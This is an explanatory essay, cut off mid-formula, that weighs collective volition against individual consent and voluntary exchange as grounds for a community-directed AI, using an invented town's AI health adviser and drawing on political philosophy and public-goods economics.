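# Collective volition as a basis for community-directed AI, compared with individual consent and voluntary exchange

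## The claim, its premises and a running example

Collective volition is the will of a group as a whole, as distinct from its members' separate wishes. In debates about artificial intelligence, it is one answer to the question of whose wishes an AI system should carry out and what gives those people the right to decide. On this view, informed people who pool their money to build a system for shared goals express a common will by doing so, and the system may act on that will. Individual consent and voluntary exchange are more familiar, competing kinds of permission, and neither requires a group to have a will. Individual consent is a person's free, informed permission for something that would otherwise wrong them. Voluntary exchange is a transfer that each party accepts in return for something from the other.

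The phrase "collective volition" entered the AI debate in June 2004, when the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky announced an essay of that name in *Update to Friendly AI theory*. The essay was about what a superintelligent AI ought to do. Political philosophers had already debated a closely related idea, Rousseau's general will, for more than two centuries.

### A town pays for a health adviser

In an invented town of 10,000 residents, 1,000 people contribute a total of $100,000 for an AI system that gives health advice. Nine hundred small givers contribute $20 each, or $18,000, and 100 large givers contribute $820 each, or $82,000. The contributors then vote on a rule that would have the system alert a relative when a user seems to be at risk. Six hundred people, all small givers, vote for the rule. Four hundred vote against it, including 300 small givers and all 100 large ones.

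So the rule passes, 60% to 40%. If votes were weighted by dollars given, it would lose, because its supporters gave $12,000 and its opponents gave $88,000. The supporters make up 6% of the whole town.

Then the town clinic adopts the system, and the 9,000 residents who paid nothing and never voted also encounter it when they come in for care. They are outsiders, people the system affects who neither contributed nor joined the group. The contributors are members, meaning that they have joined the group and accepted its way of deciding.

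The town's adviser is a community-directed AI system, meaning that a defined group sets its goals, rules or limits through a shared procedure. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) represents such a system as a function, f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y, where X is the input, each P is what one person has stated about the outputs they want, and Y is the output. In the town, X is a user's message, the Ps are the 1,000 ballots, and Y is the system's response, including any alert. If Y is the same however people fill in their ballots, the contributors have bought a product that they do not direct. Bachmann and colleagues think this is common, because AI systems often ignore such input or have no way of taking it in.

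### Five premises

Someone defending the alert rule might say that the contributors knew what they were paying for, that they built the thing together, and that the system simply carries out their will. That sounds like one claim. It is at least five:

1. A free and informed contribution expresses a will that the goal be pursued.
2. Many such contributions can form one shared will.
3. The will that counts is an informed one.
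4. This shared will has authority over members who disagree.
5. Its authority reaches outsiders.

Each of these can fail separately. A man who contributes $20 because his manager is holding the collection tin has shown that he wants to stay on good terms with his manager. Even someone who gives $20 cheerfully may be expressing a will for the town to have decent health advice, but no will about alerts, which came up afterwards. If the contributions turn out to be weak evidence of what people want, the ballots might still provide some, so the defender would keep part of the argument.

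Even if every contribution was sincere, there may be no *shared* will, only a thousand people who each wanted a cheap doctor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* gives an example from the philosopher John Searle. People are scattered around a park when it starts to rain, and each of them runs to the same shelter. They have the same destination and even avoid bumping into one another, but they aren't running there together the way a football team executes a pass play together. Whether contributors to a funding drive are more like the people in the park or the team depends on facts about them that a bank statement doesn't contain.

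The premise about information has two possible problems. The 600 may have believed that false alarms would be rare when they turn out to be common, in which case there is a shared will but it rests on a mistake. Or the premise itself may be wrong, and what people actually voted for should count, mistakes included, because nobody can be trusted to say what they would have voted for if they had known more.

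Even if all of that is true, one of the 400 can still ask why the result binds her. A walking club can have a real common will to climb the hill on Sunday without any member having a duty to turn up. If she agreed beforehand to go along with the vote, she may be bound, but her individual consent then explains why, without any appeal to what the group wants.

A unanimous vote would deal with her complaint but do nothing for the outsiders. Even if all 1,000 ballots agreed, they would not record the views of the 9,000 who had no ballot, or of any relative who gets an alarming message from a machine they have never used.

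### Wills, preferences, decisions and legitimacy

"Will" here means volition, the aim behind a person's choice, even when the choice itself is mistaken. Volition differs from both preference and decision. A preference is a leaning towards one option over another, and people have many that they never act on. A decision is the choice a person actually makes, based on what they believe at the time.

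The standard illustration comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004). Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but in a plain sense he wants box B, since he only asked for A because he thought the diamond was there. Giving him box A would fulfill his request without helping him.

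The alert rule has the same structure. A resident prefers alerts to silence, and her decision is to vote for the rule. Her volition is that people in danger get help. For some users, though, the relative who receives the alert may be the source of the danger. If the system messages a user's violent husband, it follows the resident's decision but works against her volition.

A group's will also differs from a tally of its members' preferences. Yudkowsky wrote that a strong, unmuddled preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled one held by 60%. The proportions are the same in the town, where 60% of contributors voted for the rule and the large givers, who all opposed it, are 10%. The $820 could be a sign of a strong wish or of a large bank balance.

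Legitimacy is a decision-maker's moral standing to settle a matter for others, as distinct from the quality of the decision. Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, argues that where an AI system's behaviour matters ethically, people should treat the system as the outcome of a political process rather than as a moral agent. By "political" Dai means that human wills compete and may conflict, and that each ought to be respected. People can then ask whether the outcome is legitimate separately from whether it is correct.

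Whether a rule is good and whether anyone has the standing to impose it are separate questions. A retired doctor in the town might write the best possible alert rule on her own, but she would have no standing to impose it on anyone. The contributors might hold a fair vote and still adopt a rule that frightens sick people away from asking for advice.

The first three of the five premises concern what people want, or which of their wants should count, and the last two concern standing. Better surveys, longer discussions and better ways of adding up votes could all strengthen the case that the contributors share an informed will, but binding the 400 or the 9,000 would still need a separate argument.

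### What people can decide about an AI system

The alert rule is one of many choices, and the first is whether and where to use AI for the job at all. Bachmann and colleagues call this authorisation and note that it can be conditional, as when people accept a system that filters job applications only if someone shows that its bias is low enough. They hold that each use needs its own authorisation, because developers and users constantly put AI systems to new purposes. By that standard, the contributors' vote doesn't cover the clinic's decision to adopt the adviser. Bachmann and colleagues also count everyone affected as having a stake, which would include the 9,000.

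People can also make choices within the training process, such as which kinds of data a model learns from and how to label them. In the town, somebody has to decide whether "I can't do this any more" counts as a sign of risk or as a remark about a diet. People can also decide what the training optimises, for example how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed emergency. Even the model's architecture, which is mostly a matter for engineers, affects things the public may care about, such as energy use and how far anyone can explain the outputs.

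Training feedback also shapes a model's values. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Bachmann and colleagues note that these people are typically paid annotators and that developers settle disagreements among them only implicitly. So a group of people has already influenced the model's values before any town uses it, and nobody asked whether that group had a collective will.

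Developers also write principles down, and the best-known examples are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training its Claude models. Such documents cover refusals (what the system will not do for anybody) and defaults (what it does unless asked for something else). Models can fall short of these principles, so a group that votes for one is not guaranteed the behaviour it describes. When OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026, it said that its current models did not yet fully reflect it, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

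Some of what the group wants may depend on parts of the system outside the model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the system people use also includes product features, monitoring and policy enforcement. An alert to a relative depends mostly on parts like these, since it needs a stored phone number, a detector and a rule about who checks the detector.

With $100,000, the town would almost certainly build on a model that a company had already trained, and would inherit most of the choices above. Anthropic describes a layered arrangement in which operators, the businesses and others who build on Claude, can adjust its behaviour within Anthropic's bounds, and users can adjust it further within the operator's. The contributors would together be the operator, so their collective will would have authority only within limits that someone else had set. They could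 vote for a gentler tone or a narrower range of topics, but not to deny all help to a user in mortal danger, because Anthropic wants Claude by default to give emergency contacts or basic safety information when a life is at risk, whatever the operator's instructions.

### Choices for one user and choices for everyone

Many of these decisions don't need a group. The town doesn't have to vote on how chatty its adviser is, for example. OpenAI distinguishes hard rules, which neither developers nor users can override, from defaults, which they can. A hard rule applies if a user asks for help making a bomb, but a user who asks the model to insult him for fun can generally override the default against abuse. Some defaults, such as tone, can shift as a conversation develops, while others, such as truthfulness, give way only to an explicit instruction. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual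 de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped most of its detailed rules on style in the October 2026 revision, reasoning that style should follow each user's preferences.

Other choices have to be the same for everyone. One reason is that a thousand people who share a trained model also share its training data, which can't include a set of records for Anna and exclude it for Ben. Another is that some rules protect people other than the user, and a ban on bomb-making help would protect nobody if each user could switch it off. Bachmann and colleagues also observe that complex group decisions are typically infeasible while a system is running. The contributors can't convene at two in the morning over one frightening message, so the group has to settle on principles beforehand.

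These choices create the demand for some kind of collective authority. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), which reports a survey of more than 1,000 people on how models should behave, opens by stating that "no single person or institution" should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone.

The boundary between the two kinds of choice can move. In the 2026 revision of its Model Spec, OpenAI moved its principle on controlling side effects from the top level, which users can't override, to the user level, where they can explicitly override it. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi regretted the move but said it may change little in practice.

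The town's alert rule could move too. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a working feature that does roughly what the 600 voted for, one user at a time. An adult user names another adult, who must accept within a week. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that the contact may be notified. A small trained team then reviews the case, and the contact gets a short notice only if the team shares the concern. The notice includes none of the conversation. The user can remove the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw.

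Had the town bought something like that, each of the 600 could have switched it on and each of the 400 could have left it off, with nobody outvoted. The same goes for patients at the clinic. The town would still have to make some choices in common, such as how sensitive the detector is, who reviews the cases, and above all what happens to people who never open the settings. A supporter of the rule will reply that the rule exists for this last group, since the person most in need of an alert may well be one who never named anybody. That may be right, but it is an argument for acting on people who have given no permission, so it needs a justification other than individual consent.

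## Individual consent and voluntary exchange

A nurse who reads a patient's diary wrongs him unless he has given her permission. In *Consent*, the philosopher Tom Dougherty (2021) calls such permission "permissive consent" and explains that it releases people from duties. It releases only the people who receive it, so if the patient lets the nurse read his diary, the receptionist still may not read it.

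The philosopher Arthur Ripstein points out in *Authority and Coercion*, an essay on Kant, that consent matters only where an act would otherwise be wrong. His example is a man who grows mushrooms in the shade of his neighbour's garage. If the neighbour pulls the garage down, the grower is worse off, but he had no right to the shade, so the neighbour didn't need his permission. A pharmacist who loses customers to a town's AI adviser is in the same position. Consent does matter when a user's private messages lead to a phone call to her brother, because she had a right to keep those messages private. On this view, an AI system doesn't need the consent of everyone it affects.

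### When consent counts

In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consent* (1998), A. John Simmons sorts the conditions for binding consent into five groups. The person must know the crucial facts, intend to give permission, be competent to give it, and choose voluntarily, without coercion, exploitation or undue influence. The act must also be one that consent can make acceptable. For example, most legal systems won't enforce an agreement to become a slave, even one signed willingly.

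A person also consents to an act under a certain description, as Nir Eyal explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. If a user agrees to "safety features" without being told that one of them phones her mother, she hasn't agreed to the phone call. Similarly, agreeing to a call to her sister doesn't cover calling her husband or sending her sister a transcript. Some permissions are broader. Since 2018, US federal rules have let people who donate blood in a medical trial authorise its use in any future trial. But bioethicists usually disapprove of patients telling a doctor to do whatever the doctor thinks best.

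Consent doesn't always require a signed form. A patient who holds out her arm for a routine blood test has given sufficient consent, and a resident who asks the adviser about a cold probably has too. Eyal argues that the need for full, explicit consent grows as an intervention becomes riskier, more controversial or more private. Alerting a relative is controversial and involves private information, and it is dangerous for a user with a violent husband.

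People can usually withdraw consent. A patient may refuse an operation even after agreeing to it several times, and participants in medical research may leave whenever they like. This complicates the alert rule because a user may agree to alerts in March and cancel them in June, during the crisis they were meant for. The town could let users sign something like an advance directive, which tells doctors what to do if the patient later can't decide. Eyal accepts that such a document can be fully consensual even though it binds the person's future self. He adds that a "no" to bodily treatment often counts even when the patient is too confused or badly informed to give a valid "yes". A phone call is less invasive than surgery, so the town might reasonably treat the two differently, but it would have to ask users about this in advance.

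### Tacit and hypothetical consent

Those examples mostly involve express consent, which a person gives by a word, a signature or a gesture. Tacit consent is harder to define. Simmons describes it as an act or omission, including silence, that amounts to a morally significant choice in a clear and uncoerced situation.

In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke held that only a person's own consent can subject them to political power. Because most people never expressly agree to obey a government, he relied on tacit consent. He argued that anyone who enjoys part of a government's territory tacitly consents to its laws, whether they own land there, lodge for a week or merely travel on the highway. Tacit consent binds them only while the enjoyment lasts and doesn't make them members of the society. Membership requires an express promise, which Locke considered permanent.

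A patient who uses the adviser at the town clinic looks a lot like Locke's traveller. The alert rule would apply to her only while she used the adviser, and she wouldn't become a contributor. If that is right, each of the 9,000 outsiders consents individually when they start using the adviser.

Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), replied that a person can consent tacitly only if he thinks the matter depends on his choice. Most people believe that they owe allegiance by birth, so they aren't making a choice when they stay. Leaving must also be a real option, and Hume doubted that a peasant could leave if he knew no foreign language and lived from day to day on small wages. He compared the peasant to a man carried onto a ship in his sleep. The man doesn't consent to the captain's rule by staying aboard when the alternative is to jump overboard and die.

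A patient with chest pains at the only clinic in town is in nearly the same position as Hume's man on the ship. Hume did think people sometimes consent tacitly, and his best example was a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws. The equivalent here is a resident who reads the alert rule and then drives past another clinic to reach the one that has it. Whether using the adviser counts as consent therefore depends on local facts, such as how far away the next clinic is and whether anyone mentioned the rule at the door.

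Hypothetical consent is consent that someone has not given but would give under other conditions. Simmons distinguishes what fully rational people would agree to, what real people would have agreed to if pressed, and what they would have agreed to if they had been *able*. He thinks only the last is a genuine appeal to consent. That appeal is the usual reason for treating an unconscious patient, and it would cover an adviser that calls an ambulance for a user who has passed out. "Any sensible person would want alerts" is an argument that the rule is good, not an appeal to consent. Most people at the clinic are conscious, so somebody could ask for their actual consent.

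### The Wilt Chamberlain argument

Voluntary exchange transfers rights between people. A user who permits alerts keeps her right to privacy and can cancel the permission, but a customer who pays $20 for an adviser no longer owns the $20. Promises work similarly. Kant argued in the *Science of Right* (1797) that once someone has accepted a promise, the promiser can't cancel it by announcing a change of mind.

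The best-known argument for letting exchange decide who gets what comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974):

1. Begin with any distribution of money that seems just, such as equal shares for everyone.
2. The basketball star Wilt Chamberlain signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every ticket to his team's home games.
3. A million people come to watch during the season, and each drops a quarter into a box with his name on it. He ends up with $250,000, far more than anyone else.
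4. Each fan was entitled to that quarter and chose to give it to him. Everyone who stayed at home still has what they had before.
5. So the new distribution is just as well, although it is no longer equal.

Nozick concluded that nobody can preserve a pattern like equality without constantly interfering with what people do with their own money. A defender of the town's AI adviser could similarly argue that a thousand residents spent their own money on the system, so nobody needs to discover a collective will behind the purchase.

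The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied in *Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain* (1977) that the fans are thinking about a basketball game and may not be considering the prospect of a society in which a few people are rich enough to have power over the rest. Some of them might have kept their quarters if they had considered it. Cohen also denied that the people at home are unaffected. They have the same number of dollars, but what those dollars can do for them depends partly on what other people have. Their children, who took part in no exchange, will grow up in the less equal society.

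Similarly, suppose the town's residents buy so much AI advice that the clinic lets its daytime nurse go. Each purchase was harmless on its own, but a resident who bought nothing has still lost the nurse. Nozick could answer, as in Ripstein's mushroom example, that the resident never had a right to the nurse's care. The disagreement is then about which rights people start with. More exchanges can't settle it, because an exchange is legitimate only if the parties had a right to what they traded.

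### What makes a choice voluntary

Nozick's argument also depends on what "voluntary" means. On a very thin definition, every choice is voluntary. A contribution to Liberty Matters (2015), an online discussion series, notes that this includes giving in to a threat of violence, since the victim would rather comply than be beaten. Such a choice isn't "euvoluntary", or voluntary in a fuller sense. The thin definition is consistent, but under it, the fact that someone chose an outcome does almost nothing to justify it.

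Nozick held that other people's actions make a choice non-voluntary only if those people had no right to act as they did. He imagined 26 men and 26 women who all want to marry. The most attractive pair off first, until the last man and woman can marry only each other or nobody. He argued that their choice is still voluntary because everyone else acted within their rights, and he held the same about a worker who must take a bad job or starve. Cohen pointed out that this definition oddly implies that a man whom the state justly imprisons isn't forced to be in prison.

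The philosopher Serena Olsaretti (1998), in *Freedom, Force and Choice*, also criticized building rights into the definition this way. In one of her examples, a woman is free to leave a desert city but would die in the desert. She stays because she has to, so her choice isn't voluntary. Another woman can't leave because of an electric fence, but she stays voluntarily because she has everything she could want and no wish to go. Olsaretti argues in *The Concept of Voluntariness* that a choice is not voluntary when a person makes it *because* she has no acceptable alternative, and that an objective standard of well-being determines what is acceptable.

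The economist Anthony de Jasay objected in Econlib's *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable* that acceptability is a matter of degree while an outcome is either just or unjust, so somebody has to draw a line. That is true, but doctors and courts routinely draw such lines about competence and risk. Eyal discusses a more troubling case for Olsaretti, in which a rich woman will die unless she takes a drug with horrible side effects. She has no decent alternative, yet it would be absurd to withhold the drug on the ground that her consent isn't voluntary.

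One reply is that a lack of options undermines consent only when the offer itself unfairly takes options away, as a mugger's does. This seems the most useful test for the clinic. If the clinic offers the adviser alongside its nurse, a patient who accepts has gained an option, even if she is ill and desperate. If the clinic fires the nurse and then asks patients to agree to the adviser's terms, their agreement is worth much less.

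### One will, two wills and everybody's will

When the fans pay Chamberlain, they also change what other people may do. Everybody now has a duty to leave his $250,000 alone, including people who have never heard of him, though only he and the fans agreed to the deal.

Kant's *Science of Right* distinguishes three kinds of will. A *unilateral* will is that of one person, such as someone who fences off a field that nobody owns. A *bilateral* will is that of two people who make a contract. An *omnilateral* will is that of everyone in a community, acting together through law.

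Kant held that a unilateral will can't put others under an obligation. Someone who declares "this field is mine" tells everyone else to keep off it, which they had no duty to do before. But they are as free as he is, and if his word were enough to bind them, they would be subject to his choices and no longer equally free. The duty can therefore come only from a will that includes theirs and binds him in the same way, so that he must also keep off what belongs to them. Until such a common authority exists, Kant allowed people to hold property provisionally, in the expectation of joining one.

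Kant wrote that a dual will, or any other "particular" will, can't oblige everybody either. Even if everyone else in the world ordered one man off his land, theirs would still be a unilateral will towards him. In these terms, the town's 1,000 contributors would still have only a unilateral will towards the 9,000, even if they voted unanimously for the alert rule.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy* explains that Kant tests a law by whether a whole people *could* agree to it, so an omnilateral will does not require a unanimous referendum. Hereditary privileges fail because it would be irrational for those without them to accept less. A fairly shared war tax passes even if the citizens oppose the war, since the state might have good reasons that they don't know about. Kant's standard can therefore bind everyone, but it does so by relying on what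 people could agree to rather than on what they have actually said. By Simmons's classification, it is an argument that the law is acceptable and does not involve anyone's actual consent.

### The three compared

People have historically understood consent as an individual's act, but *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) proposes formal rules for deriving a society's consent from its members' attitudes. The table uses "consent" in the ordinary, individual sense.

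| | Individual consent | Voluntary exchange | Collective volition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must agree | The person whom the act would otherwise wrong | Each party to the deal | Enough members for the result to count as the group's will |
| Whom it binds | Nobody new; it frees someone from a duty | The parties, though everyone else must respect the new ownership | All members and, in bolder versions, outsiders |
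| Whether one can leave | Usually at any time before the act | Freely before the deal, and afterwards only on its terms | It depends on the group's rules, and the system may still affect those who leave |
| What happens to dissenters | They refuse, and the act remains wrong | They keep their money or buy something else | They live under a rule they opposed |
| What happens to third parties | They keep all their own rights | They may gain or lose without having a say | They may live under the rule without having a vote |

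Each user can consent to her own alert rule, and a resident who dislikes the whole system can buy a different one. But neither consent nor exchange can settle a rule that works only if everyone has the same one. Suppose the clinic has one nurse on call at night, and the adviser determines which messages wake him and in what order. If each user could choose her own rule, any frightened user could choose to go first, and there would be no order. Eyal makes the same point about organ waiting lists, where a patient's free and informed wish to jump the queue gives her no right to do so. He also notes that hardly anyone thinks a change in traffic regulations requires each citizen's consent, even though it may affect far more lives than an operation does.

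In other cases individual consent is possible but doesn't protect anybody. If the adviser learns from the clinic's anonymised records, the main danger is a security breach, and few patients can judge how likely that is. Eyal suggests that studies of such records may need legal and technical safeguards instead of consent, plus a democratic decision about any remaining risk. This shows that the town needs some common authority, but not that the authority belongs to the people who paid for the adviser, since the town council or the clinic's managers could also set the rules.

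### Are competing products enough?

A sceptic might say that the town should never have held a vote and could have left the choice to individuals, which requires no theory of group wills. Several companies could sell advisers with different rules, residents could pick the one they liked, and each adviser could ask its users for permission before doing anything sensitive.

Individual consent is the right basis for many decisions about how an AI behaves. It works when users understand what they are choosing, have a decent alternative, and bear the main consequences themselves. The AI's tone, the topics it discusses, and alerts to a relative that an adult agrees to in advance all seem to qualify. Consent can also cover the relative who receives the alert, because the company can ask him too, as OpenAI does with its trusted contacts. Where these conditions hold, a collective decision would only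 impose the majority's choice on people who wanted something else.

But people don't have equal influence in a market. If the town's contributors split up over the alert rule and took their money with them, the 400 opponents would have $88,000 for an adviser without alerts, and the 600 supporters would have $12,000 for one with alerts. The outvoted side could buy nearly the system everyone had planned, while the majority might be unable to afford one. Nozick would see nothing wrong with this, because the money belonged to the people who gave it. Still, the difference between the budgets has nothing to do with whether alerts are a good idea, and the problem would be worse for services that benefit people who don't pay.

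Competition does little for a patient with chest pains at the only clinic in town, who can't shop around. It also does little for the night nurse, who still needs one list. And it lets a resident who wants help poisoning his neighbour look for an adviser that will provide it.

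## What people show when they pool money

Anyone who defends the town's alert rule as the contributors' will has to say what the 1,000 residents wanted when they paid for the AI health adviser. The first of the five premises is that a free and informed contribution expresses a will to see the goal pursued. This is somewhat plausible, because giving up money is a greater sacrifice than ticking a box in a survey.

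### Several reasons to give $20

A resident who gives $20 may want sick people to get better advice. She may also believe that this adviser is the best way to provide that advice, or she may know nothing about advisers and trust the retired doctor who runs the appeal. Some people give to see their names on a list of donors, and a few may hope to make money. The bank statement looks the same in every case, but contributors' motives affect what they want when circumstances change. If the doctor resigns, a contributor who gave because they trusted her may want a refund. If a better adviser becomes available, someone who cares only about the sick will want the town to switch.

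People who run funding drives have trouble interpreting contributions too. Gitcoin is a crowdfunding platform for open-source software and other public goods, which people can benefit from without paying and use without leaving less for others. Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, interviewed eight volunteers who managed its funding rounds. Six complained that the platform's original formula favoured the most popular projects too heavily. One said that strong support probably reflected both popularity and good work, and was hard to interpret. Another said that donors pick projects they know or have a connection to. A third thought the problem corrects itself, because a loud project that delivers nothing loses its supporters after a round or two. If so, a town can learn more from a resident who gives every year than from one who gives once.

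Some contributions may be favours. Pasquini (2020), in *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements*, examined two Gitcoin rounds from late 2020 and found that at least 20% of the contributions that project teams made to other projects were reciprocal. The teams may have admired each other's work, but trading favours would look the same. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, describe a similar weakness in charities generally. They think charities often work very well in small groups, but status-seeking and narrow interests often take over in larger ones.

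### Gifts, purchases, investments and fees

The terms of a payment narrow the possible reasons for it. Pasquini notes that people who back a crowdfunding campaign usually pre-order a product or receive a small share of future returns. Gitcoin's contributors get no shares, though they may benefit from the software they fund.

A resident who pre-orders a year of health advice for $20 presumably expects it to be worth at least that much to her, but she needn't care whether anyone else gets it. An investor needn't even think the adviser is good, as long as he expects other towns to buy it. A gift is better evidence of support for the goal, since the giver gets nothing in particular back, but it can leave her with very little control. If she attached no conditions and the organisers change course, she has to argue about what the gift was for, as in the dispute over early donations to OpenAI.

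Of these payments, a membership fee most clearly involves accepting the group's way of deciding, because it buys a place in the group, including a vote. The town's contributors are members, so their money was at least partly a fee. That supports the claim that they agreed to settle things by voting, but not that they wanted alerts, which nobody had proposed when they paid.

### What an informed funder would know

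Consent is binding only if the person giving it knows the crucial facts. With an AI system, some of those facts don't exist yet, because nobody, not even the company that trained the underlying model, can list everything the adviser will tell its users. People who fund a vaccine trial don't know whether the vaccine works either, but they can still be well informed if they understand that this is unknown and what could go wrong.

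By that standard, a contributor to the adviser should know what it is for, how often it gave dangerous advice in tests, and which situations nobody has tested. She should also know who can change its rules after she has paid, and what would lead the organisers to switch it off. The power to make changes is especially important for AI because the adviser could be running on a different model by June, whereas a vaccine stays the same throughout a trial. A contributor who knew that members would vote on sensitive features has given something like the broad permission a blood donor gives for future research. One who heard only that the adviser would "help people" is closer to a patient who tells the doctor to do whatever he thinks best.

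Few donors are likely to meet this standard. One of the Gitcoin managers said donors don't have time to read every project description, so a project's success depends on how many people can recall its name. Buterin and colleagues add that when a new kind of public good needs funding, often few people understand its value. An ordinary resident who gives $20 is probably making an informed endorsement of better health advice, but not of most of what the adviser will do.

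### Why silence doesn't show opposition

Economists have a standard reason to doubt that the 9,000 residents who gave nothing were in effect voting against the adviser. A small game illustrates it. Five people each have $10 and can put any part of it into a common fund. Every dollar in the fund pays 40 cents to each of the five, including those who gave nothing. Each dollar given therefore produces $2 for the group, but the giver loses 60 cents.

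If all five give everything, the fund holds $50 and each ends up with $20. If one of them keeps her money while the others give theirs, the fund holds $40 and pays everyone $16, so she ends up with $26. She is a free rider, someone who benefits from a shared good without helping to pay for it. Since the same reasoning applies to all five, purely selfish players would give nothing and finish with the $10 they started with.

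Real people are more generous than that. *Cooperation across the inequality divide* (Suchon and Théroude, 2025) pools 24 published experiments on this game, with 7,650 participants, in which some players started with more money than others. It also summarises earlier research, which usually finds that people consistently give something but tend to give less as the rounds go on. The most common explanation is that most players are willing to give as long as others do, but a minority of free riders gradually discourages them.

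So a player may give nothing because she is selfish or because she expects the others to be. Neither reason means that she dislikes the fund, which pays her 40 cents for every dollar that anyone else puts in. Buterin and colleagues describe a standard model of selfish donors who value a good differently, in which only the person who values additional funding most gives anything. Under that model, the adviser could have a single donor even if the whole town wanted it.

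Some of the 9,000 may therefore have wanted the adviser and hoped that others would pay. Others couldn't spare $20 or never heard about the appeal, and some surely thought it was a bad idea. The appeal offered no way to tell these groups apart, so the contributors can't count the silent residents as supporters.

### A personal price for each person

One response to free riding is to charge people according to what they get. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed in 1896 that a parliament should vote on each item of public spending together with the taxes to pay for it, and approve it only with near-unanimous support. Erik Lindahl developed this in 1919 into a theory of personal prices. Economists call it the "voluntary exchange" theory of public finance, because each taxpayer pays for a benefit on terms they would accept.

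Suppose the town could hire a doctor at $60 an hour to check the adviser's riskiest answers and, for simplicity, that only three residents benefit. When the doctor works ten hours a week, the last hour is worth $30 to Anna, $20 to Ben and $10 to Carla. These are their marginal benefits, meaning what they get from the last unit, and they add up to the hour's $60 cost. If the doctor worked fewer hours, an extra hour would be worth more than $60 to the three of them together, and if the doctor worked more, the last hour would be worth less than $60. The right amount of a public good is therefore the amount at which everyone's marginal benefits add up to the marginal cost. This is Samuelson's condition, named after the American economist Paul Samuelson, who set it out mathematically in 1954. He traced the underlying theory to Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers of the previous 75 years.

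Lindahl's scheme would charge Anna $30 an hour, Ben $20 and Carla $10. At those prices each of them would choose ten hours, and their payments would cover the doctor's wages exactly. Unlike shop customers, who buy different amounts at one price, they would each pay a different price for the same amount.

If the town could find these prices, people's payments would be an excellent guide to what they wanted. Samuelson objected that each person would gain by pretending to want the good less than he does. In a town of thousands, a resident who claims to get nothing from the doctor saves her whole share, and the doctor's hours hardly change. Albert and Hahnel's *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics* quotes Richard Musgrave, another leading theorist of public finance, as admitting that the benefit approach offers no way of finding out how much people truly benefit.

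### Pledges that depend on other people

Some people fail to contribute only because they fear wasting their money. The economist Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, distinguishes this fear from free riding with the example of a town that needs a dike at least six feet high to stop a flood. If everyone in the town refuses on principle to free ride, but nobody knows that the others feel the same way, they may all stay at home, because even the most principled person doesn't want to work on a dike that will never be finished.

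An assurance contract addresses the fear that a contribution will be wasted. People promise to contribute, but they pay only if the total reaches a threshold, as on many crowdfunding sites. In Tabarrok's example, a mayor announces that work on a dike will start only if enough people turn up to finish it. A selfish resident still does best by letting others do the work. The mayor could remove that temptation by starting only if everyone takes part, but then a single refusal would stop the work and leave the town to flood, and people who expect a refusal would have no reason to turn up.

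Tabarrok's solution is the *dominant* assurance contract, in which, if the drive fails, the organiser pays a bonus to those who pledged. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives a simple case. A public good costs $800 and is worth $100 to each of ten people, so each must pay $80. If the others all pledge, the tenth person gains $20 by pledging too. If they don't, she gets her money back plus a bonus of, say, $5. Pledging is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it is better for her whatever the others do.

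However, the bonus makes a pledge harder to interpret. Tabarrok shows that some people would still pledge when the price is higher than the good is worth to anyone. If the ten people had to pay $110 each for something worth $100 to each of them, nine would sign and one would refuse. The nine would sign to collect the bonus, and all nine would be relieved that the drive had failed.

The scheme also works less well when the organiser doesn't know how much people value the good. In one of Tabarrok's examples, people's values are spread evenly from zero upwards and the good costs nothing to produce. In a large group, the contract that earns the organiser the most succeeds only about half the time. The blog post *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* argues that such contracts can't usually raise much money, because it is hard to identify many people who all value a good above some minimum.

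Bonuses do help in the laboratory. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, put 280 students into groups of ten. Each group had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project. If the group reached the target, every member received a private amount between 20 and 100, whether or not they had contributed. Every project was worth at least 469 to its group, so all were worth funding.

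With an ordinary refund and no bonus, groups funded 74 of 170 projects, or 43.5%. A 20% bonus on refunded pledges raised this to 60.5%. When only pledges from the first minute earned the bonus, the rate was 67.0%, although the difference between the two bonus schemes could be due to chance. The 96 projects that groups failed to fund without a bonus were worth at least one and a half times what they cost, so those failures did not show a lack of interest. About 22% of members gave nothing in failed campaigns without a bonus, compared with 8% in failed campaigns with one. The students valued the projects similarly with and without a bonus, so much of the difference in giving came from the refund terms.

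A bonus might also help contributors who know little about a project. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2025) argue in *Signaling Quality* that organisers with strong projects are more willing to offer one because they are less likely to have to pay it. Still, an organiser's confidence that the town will fund an adviser is very weak evidence of how the adviser will treat a frightened patient.

### Quadratic funding

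Assurance contracts can tell the town whether enough people will pay, but not how much each of them wants the adviser. Quadratic funding, the proposal of Buterin and colleagues, aims to get closer to that. People give what they like, and a sponsor such as a foundation tops up the gifts so that the project's total funding is

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

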